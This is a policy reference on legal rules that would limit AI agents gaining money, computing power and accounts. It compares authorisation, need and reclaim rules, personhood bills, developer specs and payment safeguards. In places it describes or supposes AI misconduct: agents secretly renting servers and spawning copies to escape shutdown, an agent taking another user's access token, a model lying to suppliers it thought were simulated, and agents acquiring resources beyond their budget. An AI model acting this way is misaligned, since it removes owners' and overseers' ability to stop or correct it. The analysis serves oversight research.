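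Requiring specific terms is the best way to deal with vague instructions. "Run this shop" would no longer authorise an agent to pay for a server. The owner would have to add cloud companies to the list of sellers and set a budget for them, which would show that she had at least considered such purchases. The agent would be less useful to her, because it couldn't take advantage of a bargain from a seller she hadn't listed.

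A written limit would also make the law on unexpected actions more useful. If the cloud company could check the owner's permission and saw that it covered only snacks, the company could hardly claim it had no reason to think the rental would surprise her. Article 8 might then prevent it from collecting the rent, which would give cloud companies a reason to check.

The cap has to cover promises as well as payments. Suppose the permission allows $50 a month for web hosting, and the agent signs a twelve-month contract at $50 a month. Each payment is within the limit, but the contract commits the owner to $600. Withdrawing the permission a week later would stop further purchases but would not cancel the contract, because under UETA the signature would still count as hers.

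An expiry date is the most effective safeguard when an owner is dead or absent. If the permission lasts thirty days and allows one payment of $180 a week, the agent can make at most five payments, or $900, after its owner dies. This works only if the permission doesn't renew automatically and covers all the agent's money. It wouldn't stop the weather agent, which earns its own money and can use the key to its wallet. To stop that agent, software outside its control would have to hold the key and stop signing payments once the permission expired. The right to withdraw permission is less useful here because nobody who knows about the agent is left to use it.

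A law that demands specific permission and frequent renewal may make careless approval worse, because owners would have more requests to approve and people tend to read each request less carefully when they receive more of them. An owner with ten agents on thirty-day permissions would face about 120 renewals a year, plus further requests whenever she added a supplier. Longer permissions would reduce the number of requests but leave an abandoned agent running for longer. A reasonable compromise might be to allow long permissions for small budgets with familiar sellers, and require a new decision for anything that lets an agent obtain computing power or accounts.

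None of this stops an operator who wants the agent to spread. He can write a specific permission with a high cap and renew the permission every month. If the rules allow it, he can also give the agent a key he cannot revoke. A legal maximum on the cap would slow him, but he could divide the work among several agents. The right to withdraw permission helps only if the law forbids him to give it up. He would then commit an offence by putting an agent beyond his control, even if he had authorised every purchase it made.

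## Who owns the proceeds and what they may buy

A lawmaker who gave up on a rule based on permission could instead let an AI system earn as much as its operator likes, provided that every dollar belongs to a person. This would hardly disturb ordinary commerce, but an agent can spend money that it doesn't own. Another option is to let the system gain only what its assigned task needs. That works well when the task is to buy a pair of shoes, but badly when it is to run a business that is meant to grow.

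### Laws that keep property with people

AI systems can't own anything in the United States because the law doesn't treat them as persons. Legal personhood is the ability to bear rights and duties. Companies have it, which is why they can own buildings and pay fines. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to prevent AI systems from gaining legal personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Four of those states now have such a law.

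| State | What the measure does | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and environmental entities | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI and software from the word "person" | Law since April |
| Oklahoma | Would declare that AI systems are not persons | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
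| Ohio | Would also bar AI from property and company office | In committee |
| Missouri | Much like Ohio's | Not law by September |
| Wisconsin | Would have barred AI from marriage and all other legal rights | Not law by September |

The early measures had little to do with AI. Idaho's predates ChatGPT, and the public debate over it was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. After a local vote in Washington State gave a river legal rights, a legislator responded with a bill that listed AI alongside weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

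The newer bills about AI are popular with legislators. Oklahoma's passed the House by 94 votes to 2 before it "got caught up in the Senate", its author said in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). A Tennessee law, which the law firm Orrick dates to 23 April, excludes software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of a person, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The White House, however, intervened against a Missouri bill that would have denied AI personhood and banned harmful deepfakes, according to The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*.

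### Who gets the $70 in Ohio

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* shows what an ownership rule looks like in detail. Under the bill:

- the law would not recognise an AI system as able to own, control or hold title to property, including financial accounts and digital assets;
- all assets that a system generates or manages would belong to "the person responsible for" its development, deployment or operation;
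- no AI system could serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any such appointment would be void;
- no AI system could bear liability, so the owner or user who directed it would answer for harm.

The snack shop's weekly $70 would go to its owner, who deploys the agent. But the company that trained the model is responsible for the "development", and the bill doesn't give either of them priority. It also defines an AI system's "owner" as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates it, so under a literal reading the company could claim a share of the money. A court would almost certainly side with the shopkeeper, and her contract with the company probably settles the matter.

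If the agent secretly rented a server with the $70, the money would still be hers under the bill, and so would whatever the server earned. An ownership rule would therefore allow both the innocent shop and the acquisition loop, because the loop doesn't require the AI system to own anything.

The rule is more useful after something has gone wrong, because putting every asset in some person's name gives creditors and tax authorities somebody to pursue. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Another clause of the Ohio bill, which bears more directly on acquisition, would require owners to keep "proper oversight and control measures" over any system that could affect people's welfare or property, and a failure to supervise could count as negligence. That duty would cover an employer who forgot about an agent that was still charging the company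 card.

The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* objects that banning AI "ownership" of digital assets could halt experiments with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and release money automatically. The bill's wording doesn't forbid automation, since it assigns the assets to a person and lets the program keep running. But the bill also uses the word "controlling" alongside "owning", which is vague enough that a cautious company might well avoid smart contracts until a court had clarified the term.

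Ohio's bill may never become law. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the 2025–2026 session ends, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025. Like Ohio's bill, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* excludes AI from the word "person" and declares that AI systems are not sentient.

### A company with nobody in it

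The laws on personhood leave companies alone, and a company might be all that an AI system needs. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued for years that American law already lets software hold property through a limited liability company (LLC), a business that is legally separate from its owners, who are called members. Bayern (2021), in *In the Company of Robots*, sets out a technique for creating an LLC with no members at all. In outline:

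1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, which obliges the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She puts money or other property into the company.
4. She resigns as a member and doesn't replace herself.

The company remains a legal person and owns its bank account. The program owns nothing, but it makes every decision about the account. It can be as simple as a script that buys the same stock every Monday. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, concluded that software can get "basic legal personhood or at least a very close surrogate of it", including the power to make contracts and to sue. The idea dates from 2014, and an early example was software that manages a network of vending machines.

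Many states' laws dissolve a company that has gone without members for a set period, often 90 days. Founders could try to avoid this by making two companies the sole members of each other, with no human member in either. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern argued that regulators would find these structures very hard to prevent, because founders can choose among many jurisdictions and techniques. He added that new statutes in Vermont and Wyoming come close to being safe harbours, which would protect founders who met the conditions from legal challenge.

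The Tennessee law doesn't address this. Its sponsors advertised it as a response to "robot CEOs", but the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* also explains that companies may still count as persons. An AI system couldn't hold an office that Tennessee reserves for a "person", but a human director could always follow the software's recommendations without violating the new definition. AI Frontiers likewise notes that these laws don't settle whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation.

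Ohio's bill comes closer. It would void the appointment of an AI system as a manager "or similar role", and a court might apply that to a program that an operating agreement puts in charge. But the clause on proceeds could still let the memberless company keep the money, because the bill defines a "person" as a human being or any entity with legal personhood. The company could itself be the person responsible for operating the AI system. The proceeds would then belong to a person, as the rule requires, but no human being could claim any of them. To prevent this, the rule would have to require that the proceeds ultimately belong to a living person.

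For now this is a small gap. A person has to set up the company, and banks usually ask which people own or control a company before opening an account for it. An agent doesn't need a company just to buy things with stablecoins.

### Title and the key

Legal title determines who is entitled to money, but whoever holds a wallet's private key controls where the money goes. In most commerce, control stays largely with the legal owner because an intermediary checks title. A bank moves money on its customer's instructions, and a land registry records a sale only if the seller owned the house. A blockchain checks only that the transfer was signed with the right key.

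Suppose the agent that sells weather summaries has saved $3,640 in a wallet whose key only the agent can use, and its owner is alive and wants the money. Under Ohio's bill the money is plainly hers, but she can't sue the agent, since the bill voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable, and a court order would have no effect on a program that nobody else can operate. She could ask the company that issued the stablecoin to freeze the address, which would stop the agent from spending the money but wouldn't by itself return it to her.

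Giving the owner a copy of the key isn't enough either, because the agent would still have its own copy, and whichever of them moved the money first would keep it. A regulator who cared about control would have to establish that the owner can move the money without the agent's help and that she can stop the agent from moving it, neither of which a title document shows.

| Arrangement | Who has title? | Can the owner take the money back? | Can she stop the agent spending it? |
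|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | A company | Yes | Yes, since people made the payments |
| An agent with a company card | A company | Yes | Yes, by cancelling the card |
| A wallet whose key both hold | The owner | Only if she moves first | Only by emptying it |
| A wallet whose key only the agent can use | The owner | No | Only with help from the stablecoin's issuer |
| A memberless company's bank account | The company | There is no human owner | A court or the bank could |

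The memberless company alarms people more than the wallet does, but a court could reach the company's bank account much more easily than the wallet. The case in the fourth row is the riskiest, and an ownership rule would not prohibit it.

### The case for letting AI systems own property

In contrast to Ohio's approach, the scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, because this would give the systems a reason to trade with people peacefully. Their argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

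It starts from a future in which capable AI systems have goals that differ from ours. People would want to shut such a system down before it could do harm, and the system would want to disable them before they could. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. With some made-up payoffs, one side's results might be:

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
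|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Attacking pays better in both columns, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

Repeated trade can change this. Suppose mutual peace brings each side 3 per round, while an attack brings 4 once and then ends all cooperation, leaving the attacker with 1 in every later round. Over ten rounds, a side that attacks in the first round collects 13, while two peaceful sides collect 30 each. Peace is then the better choice, at least while neither side knows which round will be the last.

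Property and contract rights matter because each side has to believe they will deal with each other again. If people can confiscate whatever an AI system earns, it gains nothing by dealing honestly now in the hope of being paid later, but it does gain if a court will enforce the bargain. Keeping its earnings also gives the system something to lose. AI Frontiers argues that a judge could punish an agent by fining it or cutting off its computing power, because an agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them. Without such penalties, a victim might struggle to hold anyone accountable for what an autonomous agent did, because it can be hard to find a person or company at fault.

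The argument rests on several assumptions, the first being that neither side can win outright. If the attacker could take 4 in every round, it would get 40 over ten rounds, which is more than the 30 it would get from peace. An AI system with that much power would have little reason to use a court.

People must also have something to sell. Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee the weaker side a living. If a company can run another copy of an agent for $50 a week, it won't pay a person much more than $50 for the same work.

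A court also has to identify whom to punish. If an agent that owes a $1,000 fine starts three copies of itself and shuts down, the court has to decide whether one, all or none of the copies owe the money. Companies raise a milder form of this problem, but as AI Frontiers concedes, fines on a company work because the people behind it fear prison, lawsuits and angry shareholders. An AI system has to respond to the fine itself. There is little sign that current agents would, as most of Bottleneck Labs' agents went to sleep when they were given real money and told to make more.

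Critics worry that the rights would do harm even if everyone respected them. An AI system could save and invest for decades without ever breaking a contract, until it owned a large part of the economy. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a report on the state bills, says that personhood might encourage safe behaviour or might let AI systems "legally accumulate resources", and doesn't take a side. AI Frontiers answers that a sufficiently powerful system could gather wealth without legal rights. That is true, but it does little to address the critics' worry.

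The hardest problem is confiscation. An agent has little reason to rely on property that its operator can take back, so the law has to stop her from doing so. But money that the operator can't take back is what makes resource acquisition dangerous, because she loses one of her means of stopping the agent. A small legal exception can't resolve this conflict.

This makes the proposal a poor fit for today's shop agents, whose operators can switch them off and don't need to bargain with them. It might suit a world where people could no longer switch AI systems off. A legislature could allow for both cases by denying AI systems property now and reconsidering later, but none of the state measures does both. The Regulatory Review suggests a ten-year sunset clause, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science of AI minds had materially changed. AI Frontiers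 prefers narrow restrictions to a general ban on personhood and suggests AI access to bank accounts as a possible target. Restricting that access would reach further into commerce than Ohio's measure, since Andon Market's agent has a bank account, by its own description, but owns nothing.

### What a task needs

A purpose rule would forbid an AI system to gain more than its assigned task needs, regardless of whose money it is. This works well for a single purchase. An agent told to buy canvas shoes for $50 or less needs a way to pay for them, a delivery address and perhaps an account with the shop. It needs these only until the shoes arrive, and it never needs a second card, permanent permission to charge the first one, or a server.

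Even here, "needs" can mean two things. Suppose a price-comparison service charges $1 and would save the owner $8. The agent could buy the shoes without the service, so a strict reading forbids paying for it, though any sensible shopper would. A looser reading allows any purchase that is worth more to the task than it costs, and most businesses would insist on this reading.

The looser reading would allow some thefts. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 took an access token from another user, and the token did help with its task. A purpose rule, like an authorisation test, would have to leave such thefts to the laws on theft and hacking.

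The looser reading causes more serious trouble when the task has no end. Once the shoe agent has bought the shoes, it has no use for an extra $230. But the snack shop's agent, which has instructions to grow the business, can use $230 to open another shop and the next $230 to open one more. Under the looser reading, this agent "needs" every resource that earns more than it costs, so it never has enough. The rule also allows the most acquisition by the agents that are best at making money, which are also most able to complete the acquisition loop.

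An owner could restore the limit by defining the task more narrowly, for example as "run up to three shops in this city". That helps, but the limit then comes from her instructions, so the purpose rule becomes a test of authorisation again. It has the same weakness as before if she prefers to leave the task open.

A better way to save the rule is to compare each resource with a less powerful one that would do the same job. Computer security has a similar principle, called least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. If the shop needs a website, a $20 hosting plan would provide one, and so would a powerful server that can run a language model, but an agent that chose the server would have to justify the choice. An inspector can make this comparison without knowing what the agent was thinking. The comparison is also clear for some resources, such as the model's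 weights, which hardly any shop needs its agent to hold. It helps least with money, because a larger sum is always somewhat better for growth than a smaller one.

### The rules developers give their models

AI developers face a version of this problem when they decide how far their models should go in pursuing a task. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) refers to a section titled "No other objectives" and explains that even benefiting humanity, the company's mission, is not a goal for its models to pursue autonomously. On that principle, a shop agent would not be allowed to save part of its takings for a charity it admired, however good the charity.

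OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. The aim, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, was for models to use judgment where their instructions run out, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions. Several of the rules he describes would apply to an agent with money:

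- **Shutdown.** The model must support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and keep its actions understandable. An agent that rented a server to survive being switched off would break this rule even if the server made a profit.
- **Delegation.** The model must not get round a prohibition by having someone else do the forbidden thing. If an agent may not rent servers, it may not hire another agent to rent one.
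- **Checking.** The model should ask when a person might not endorse a request on reflection, or when there is an opportunity she may want. A second shop is such an opportunity.
- **Side effects.** The model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, but this is now a user-level principle, which means that a user can explicitly override it.

On standing authority, the Spec says that a model may consider what its user would want if she thought longer, but must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as her decision. An agent that rents a server because it is sure its owner would approve breaks this rule.

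The change on side effects works in the opposite direction. OpenAI lowered the principle from root level, where no user could override it, so an owner can now tell her agent to ignore side effects. Most unneeded gains are side effects, such as an account left open after a job or a server still running after the website has moved, so she would be waiving the rule most likely to catch them. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the change, although the answer he got from a Claude Opus model was that it made no practical difference. OpenAI kept a related rule at root level: unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, the model must treat side effects as real even when it seems to be in a simulation or a test. That rule would apply to a model that lied to its suppliers in a vending benchmark because it had guessed that they were imaginary.

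*Claude's new constitution* calls Anthropic's constitution "the final authority on how we want Claude to be and to behave" and requires other training and instructions to be consistent with its letter and spirit. An operator's instruction to "Do whatever it takes" is therefore not supposed to override it. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Character may be the better guide in unforeseen cases, such as an agent's first chance to buy its own server. But a legislature can't easily write character into a statute, and an inspector can't check a server bill against it.

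Both documents describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. A person who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to follow other rules or none.

### Spending profits on computing power

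Everything difficult about the purpose rule comes together when an agent spends its profits on the means of running itself. Suppose the snack shop's agent has some savings and an instruction to reinvest them. It could buy any of the following:

| Purchase | What the shop gains | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| More crisps | More to sell | Nothing it can use elsewhere |
| More model fees | Better stock forecasts | More time to reason about each decision |
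| A second copy, for a second kiosk | Another source of income | Another copy of itself at work |
| A backup server with another cloud company | Sales continue during an outage | It can survive the closure of its first account |
| A server that runs an open-weight model | No more model fees | It no longer depends on a developer |

Every purchase has an ordinary business reason, whether the agent is buying crisps or computing power. Crisps are harmless because the agent can do little with them except sell them. Computing power, however, increases what the agent can do next, even if that wasn't why the agent bought it.

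The backup server is the hardest of the five to judge. Businesses routinely keep a spare system with a different company, and an owner who lost a weekend's sales to an outage would welcome one. But if she closed the first account to stop the agent, the spare would keep it running. The server's purpose doesn't distinguish these cases, because it is meant to keep the system running in both. As with the secret server, it matters more whether she knows about the second account and can close it too.

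At first, the last purchase looks like a clear violation of a purpose rule. The shop pays $50 a week in model fees. If a suitable server costs $2 an hour, running it all week costs $336. An agent that moved itself there would spend nearly seven times as much to do the same job, and an inspector could fairly conclude that the move served something other than the shop.

But if one server could handle several shops, it could save the owner money as her business grew. With six shops, she would pay $300 a week in model fees, still less than the server would cost. With seven, she would pay $350, and it would be cheaper to let her agent move to a machine where no AI developer could cut it off.

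## Candidate rules tested on real cases

A legislature might write any of four short rules about AI systems and resources, but none gives a sensible answer in every case. A flat ban does worst because it stops even ordinary shopping. Requiring both authorisation and a way to take resources back works better than any single rule. The rules, choice of cases and verdicts are this reference's own, not those of a court or regulator.

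1. The flat ban: no AI system may acquire money or computing power.
2. The authorisation rule: no AI system may acquire them without an identified operator's authorisation.
3. The need rule: no AI system may acquire more of them than its authorised task needs.
4. The reclaim rule: no AI system may control resources that no person can reclaim and shut off.

Here, "acquire" means to gain control of something, so a token that lets an agent spend $45 counts. If the word meant legal ownership, the flat ban would prohibit nothing in the United States, where AI systems can't own anything.

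### Seven cases

- **Chatbot purchase.** The snack shop's owner asks a chatbot to buy $45 shoes and approves the payment.
- **Standing order.** Her agent pays the wholesaler up to $180 a week under a signed mandate that lasts a year.
- **Data through x402.** The agent pays 2 cents for a weather forecast from a stablecoin wallet.
- **Restocking.** An agent with instructions to run the shop chooses the stock and pays for it from the takings, much as Luna does at Andon Market.
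- **Copies with consent.** The agent rents servers to run copies of itself for more shops, and the owner has agreed.
- **Vanished owner.** The owner of an agent that sells weather summaries has died, and the agent keeps trading from a wallet whose key only it can use.
- **Budget exhausted.** An agent runs out of budget and carries on with resources that nobody gave it.

A good rule should allow the two purchases, the standing order and the restocking. It should stop the ownerless agent and the agent that has run out of budget. It should allow the copies only if the owner can find and shut down every one. Someone who thinks no AI system should run copies of itself, or that an ownerless agent selling weather summaries is harmless, would grade the rules differently.

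| Case | Sensible result | Flat ban | Authorisation rule | Need rule | Reclaim rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot purchase | Allow | Bans | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Standing order | Allow | Bans | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Data through x402 | Allow | Bans | Allows, if she can show whose agent it is | Probably allows | Depends on who can use the wallet's key |
| Restocking | Allow | Bans | Allows | Allows | Allows |
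| Copies with consent | Allow if she can shut them all down | Bans | Allows | Allows if the task is to grow | Allows if she can shut them all down |
| Vanished owner | Stop | Bans | Unclear | Allows the trade, perhaps not the savings | Bans |
| Budget exhausted | Stop | Bans | Bans | May allow | May allow |

Ranking the rules by their number of correct answers would be a mistake, because four of the seven cases are ordinary commerce and a law that banned nothing would get at least those four right.

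### Wrongful bans and misses

The flat ban's one advantage is that an inspector doesn't need to know what anyone agreed to or what the money was for. But it would block an enormous number of harmless transactions. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, reports that the payment company Alipay handled 120 million transactions started by agents in one week of February 2026. If one in a million of those had been dangerous, a rate made up for illustration, the ban would have stopped 120 dangerous payments and almost 120 million harmless ones.

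A drafter could exempt money that an agent only passes on to a seller. That would allow the shoe purchase but not the restocking, because the shop's agent also takes money in. The flat ban prohibits both dangerous cases, but an agent that has already taken what it wasn't given is unlikely to stop because of a statute. The ban also doesn't cover resources other than money and computing power, such as staff who pay for purchases themselves because an AI manager asks them to.

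The authorisation rule wrongly bans very little, and when it does, it mainly harms honest people who can't prove they gave authorisation. An x402 payment shows two addresses, so an owner who authorised the forecast may have nothing to connect her with the wallet that paid for it. The more serious problems are that the rule allows copies she has approved but can't stop, and that it is unclear how it applies once she is dead. It does deal properly with the agent that has run out of budget, because nobody authorised what it took.

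The need rule could prohibit ordinary profit. The snack shop makes a $70 profit in a week. If the agent's task is to keep the shelves full, it doesn't need a surplus, and a strict inspector could call the $70 illegal. Small purchases would also be hard to judge. A daily forecast costs $7.30 a year, and the agent might change its order on only ten of those days. Somebody would have to decide whether it needed the other 355 forecasts. Yet the rule lets an agent with instructions to grow acquire without limit, and an agent whose budget has run out can truthfully report that its task needs more.

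The reclaim rule would wrongly ban the forecast if only the agent could use the wallet's key, even if the wallet held no more than $20. The owner could easily avoid this by having a wallet company hold the key. The rule should apply only to what the agent still holds, because nobody can reclaim $180 already spent on crisps. It should also set a time limit, because an owner who must sue abroad for six months to recover a server can't usefully reclaim it. A reasonable limit would be one day, without needing the agent's cooperation.

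With those repairs, the reclaim rule correctly handles the copies and the dead owner. It misses the agent that has run out of budget, because the rightful owner may well be able to take back whatever the agent took. It also misses an agent that a departed employee set up on the company's card, because the company could cancel the card in minutes, though nobody there knows that it should.

A law that combined the authorisation rule with the repaired reclaim rule would classify all seven cases correctly if the owner keeps access to the wallet that pays for the forecasts. The purchases pass both rules, the copies pass if the owner can shut them down, the dead owner's agent fails the reclaim rule, and the agent that took extra resources fails the authorisation rule. Adding the need rule would bring back the arguments about profit without catching any case in the table that the other two rules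 miss.

But these verdicts assume that somebody knows what the owner authorised and whether she can still stop the agent. An inspector would have to establish both, preferably before anything went wrong. The cases of the departed employee's agent and the operator who wants his agent to spread also remain unresolved.

### A ban with a safe harbour

A safe harbour, which protects anyone who meets its conditions, could turn those hard questions into facts that people can check in advance. The prohibition might read:

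*No person may operate an AI system that gains or keeps control of money, computing power or accounts unless the operator has authorised the gain and a person can, within a day, reclaim what the system still holds and shut the system off.*

An operator would be safe from prosecution under this law if she met six conditions:

1. A named person. A living adult accepts responsibility for the agent, so a company with no members wouldn't qualify.
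2. A cap. The permission sets a maximum for all the agent's payments and promises together.
3. An expiry date. All spending stops on that date unless the named person renews the permission, and that includes spending from money the agent has earned.
4. A working off-switch. The named person can stop both the spending and the software without the agent's help.
5. A record. She keeps the permission, any changes to it, and the transactions.
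6. Separate approval for copies. General permission to run a business never covers computing power used to run further copies of the agent. She has to approve their number, their location and an end date.

An operator who failed a condition would lose the certainty of the safe harbour but would not automatically be guilty. She might have to show in some other way that she had authorised her agent and could stop it. This leniency matters because people will forget renewals. Criminal penalties should be reserved for operators who knowingly put an agent beyond anyone's control.

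The expiry date helps most in the case of the vanished owner. Suppose her permission lasts thirty days, a wallet company holds the key, and she dies on the tenth day. The agent keeps earning a surplus of $70 a week for another 20 days, $200 in total, and then the company stops signing payments. The agent stops because it can't pay its model fees. The company could hand the balance to her heirs.

The cap includes promises because of cases like the vending agent that sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It also limits the damage when somebody tricks an agent. Mastercard describes a viral video in which an agent agreed to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. A $180 cap would have stopped that purchase, but it would still have let the agent pay $170 for the loaf.

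Separate approval for copies is the condition aimed most directly at the acquisition loop. If an agent may start one copy a month and each copy may do the same, there will be 4,096 agents after a year. There will be only two if the owner approves a single copy and that approval doesn't let the copy make more. The condition needs a workable definition of copying, because cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a program on busy days. Approval could be required for any machine on which the agent can install software, so buying answers from a hosted model would need no extra approval. One approval could cover up to, say, five machines in an account that the owner can close.

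An operator who wants the agent to spread would still set generous terms. The law would therefore need to set a maximum for the cap and require a regulator's approval above some number of copies. Both limits should apply to the combined total of everything he runs. The off-switch condition is harder to meet dishonestly, since he would have to keep the ability to shut the agent down even if he wanted to give it up.

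### Who has proposed similar conditions

Most of these ideas already appear in discussions of payments, where the aim is to protect customers and banks, not to keep AI systems under human control. The Mills Review comes closest. In July 2026 it recommended that the FCA consider minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including valid instructions, a link to an identity, and verifiable mandates that set out scope, limits and revocation. It also recommended standards for auditing what agents do. The FCA's board and executives decide what to do with these recommendations.

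*What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, suggests tokens limited in time and scope and a right for consumers to pause, reverse or cap an agent's activity. It also splits authorisation into two stages. If a user gives an agent £100 a month, a court or regulator would first ask whether she granted that budget, and then whether each purchase fell within it. This handles standing authority sensibly, but if the budget set only an amount, the agent could spend the £100 on servers to run copies of itself and the purchase would pass both stages.

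The condition that copies need separate approval draws more on the Beijing statement, which would forbid AI systems from copying themselves without explicit human approval. Neither Mills nor Pinsent Masons proposes such a condition.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has the simplest approach to responsibility. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) told businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built it. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Under this guidance, a shop could not excuse an agent's illegal refund policy by saying that no person had chosen it. But the guidance concerns how businesses treat their customers, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that treated every customer well and spent the profits on copies of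 itself.

UK officials differ on how closely people should supervise agents, but less than it first appears. The CMA wants a "human in the loop" who actively checks that an agent is making correct decisions. In its examples, an experienced person regularly reviews what the agent has done rather than approving each action. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic", as Pinsent Masons reported. The safe harbour likewise requires a new decision only at renewal or when copies are involved. Breeden's wider concern was financial stability, and she argued that AI "could amplify volatility" when markets are under stress, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

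The FCA has moved steadily towards rules during 2026:

- In March it promised to consider whether payments regulation needed to change, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026).
- In October it planned a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, as PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported.
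- In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company that builds such agents may need a licence even if it calls itself a technology provider. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

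American regulators are less likely to write detailed conditions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described its approach to AI as targeted enforcement without burdensome regulations in *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), a paper for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The paper doesn't discuss agents that buy things. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement confirming that AI products are not exempt from the ban on deceptive business conduct, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The proposal would help a customer whose shopping agent secretly favoured certain sellers, but it doesn't address what agents may acquire.

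Even so, one of the FTC's older cases is a useful guide to off-switches. The FTC alleged that joining Amazon's Prime subscription took one or two clicks, while canceling required going through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion and must provide a simple way to cancel. A legislature could likewise require that stopping an agent be no harder than starting one.

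In September, US lawmakers took up AI agents that move money. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) sums up the issue as who sent the agent and who takes responsibility. According to Mills, the European Union is using its AI Act and PSD3, a payment services directive, to deal with agents' authorisation.

### What payment systems supply and what they lack

Payment companies have built much of what the first five conditions need, though no single system provides all of it.

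| Condition | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Banks check who holds a card; Stripe vouches for owners who open cloud accounts | An x402 payment names nobody |
| Cap | AP2 budgets, wallet limits, Stripe's monthly limit for each provider | A total across all of them, and any limit on promises |
| Expiry date | Single-use tokens and mandates that expire | An expiry date for money in a wallet that the agent controls |
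| Off-switch | Cancelling a card, revoking a token or permission | A way to stop the software, or a contract it has already signed |
| Record | Signed mandates and receipts, public blockchains | What the purchase was for |
| Approval for copies | Lists of permitted sellers that leave out cloud companies | A field that describes what a server will run |

Without a combined total, an agent's spending is easy to underestimate. Suppose the snack shop's agent has a mandate for $180 a week at the wholesaler, a wallet that releases $20 a week, and accounts with ten cloud providers at Stripe's default limit of $100 a month each. It can spend about $1,870 a month, more than half of it on computing power, while each system correctly reports that it is within its limit. The owner's bank might be able to add up the card payments, but it has no access to the wallet's records.

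The UK also has no registry of AI agent operators, and Mills warns that a firm can't tell an honest agent from an impersonator when neither has a verified identity. Revocation works differently from platform to platform, so an owner who wanted to stop everything at once might have to contact her bank, her wallet company and several cloud providers while the agent kept running.

Some obstacles are legal. UK payment rules require "strong customer authentication", a check of at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something she has, and something she is, such as her fingerprint. An agent has no fingerprint, and Pinsent Masons argues that the existing exemptions offer only limited alternatives. The Treasury is due to respond by the end of 2026 to a consultation on these checks and on payments by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

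### What it would cost small users

Mills expects smaller firms to face disproportionate costs if they have to meet different requirements for each payment scheme and platform, but gives no figures. A rough estimate suggests that the burden depends heavily on how much the agent does. If the permission takes an hour to set up and ten minutes a month to review and renew, the owner would spend three hours on it in the first year. At $30 an hour, her time would be worth $90, about 2.5% of the snack shop's annual surplus of $3,640, which is annoying but bearable. With ten agents she would spend 30 hours, worth $900.

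If an agent only buys a 2-cent forecast each day, $90 is about twelve times what it spends in a year, and few people would pay it. A law could exempt agents that hold no more than $50, can't receive payments and can't rent servers. The limit would have to apply per person, not per wallet, or an operator could give one agent $50,000 by splitting it across a thousand wallets. But wallet companies would then have to know who their customers are, so even exempt users would lose some anonymity.

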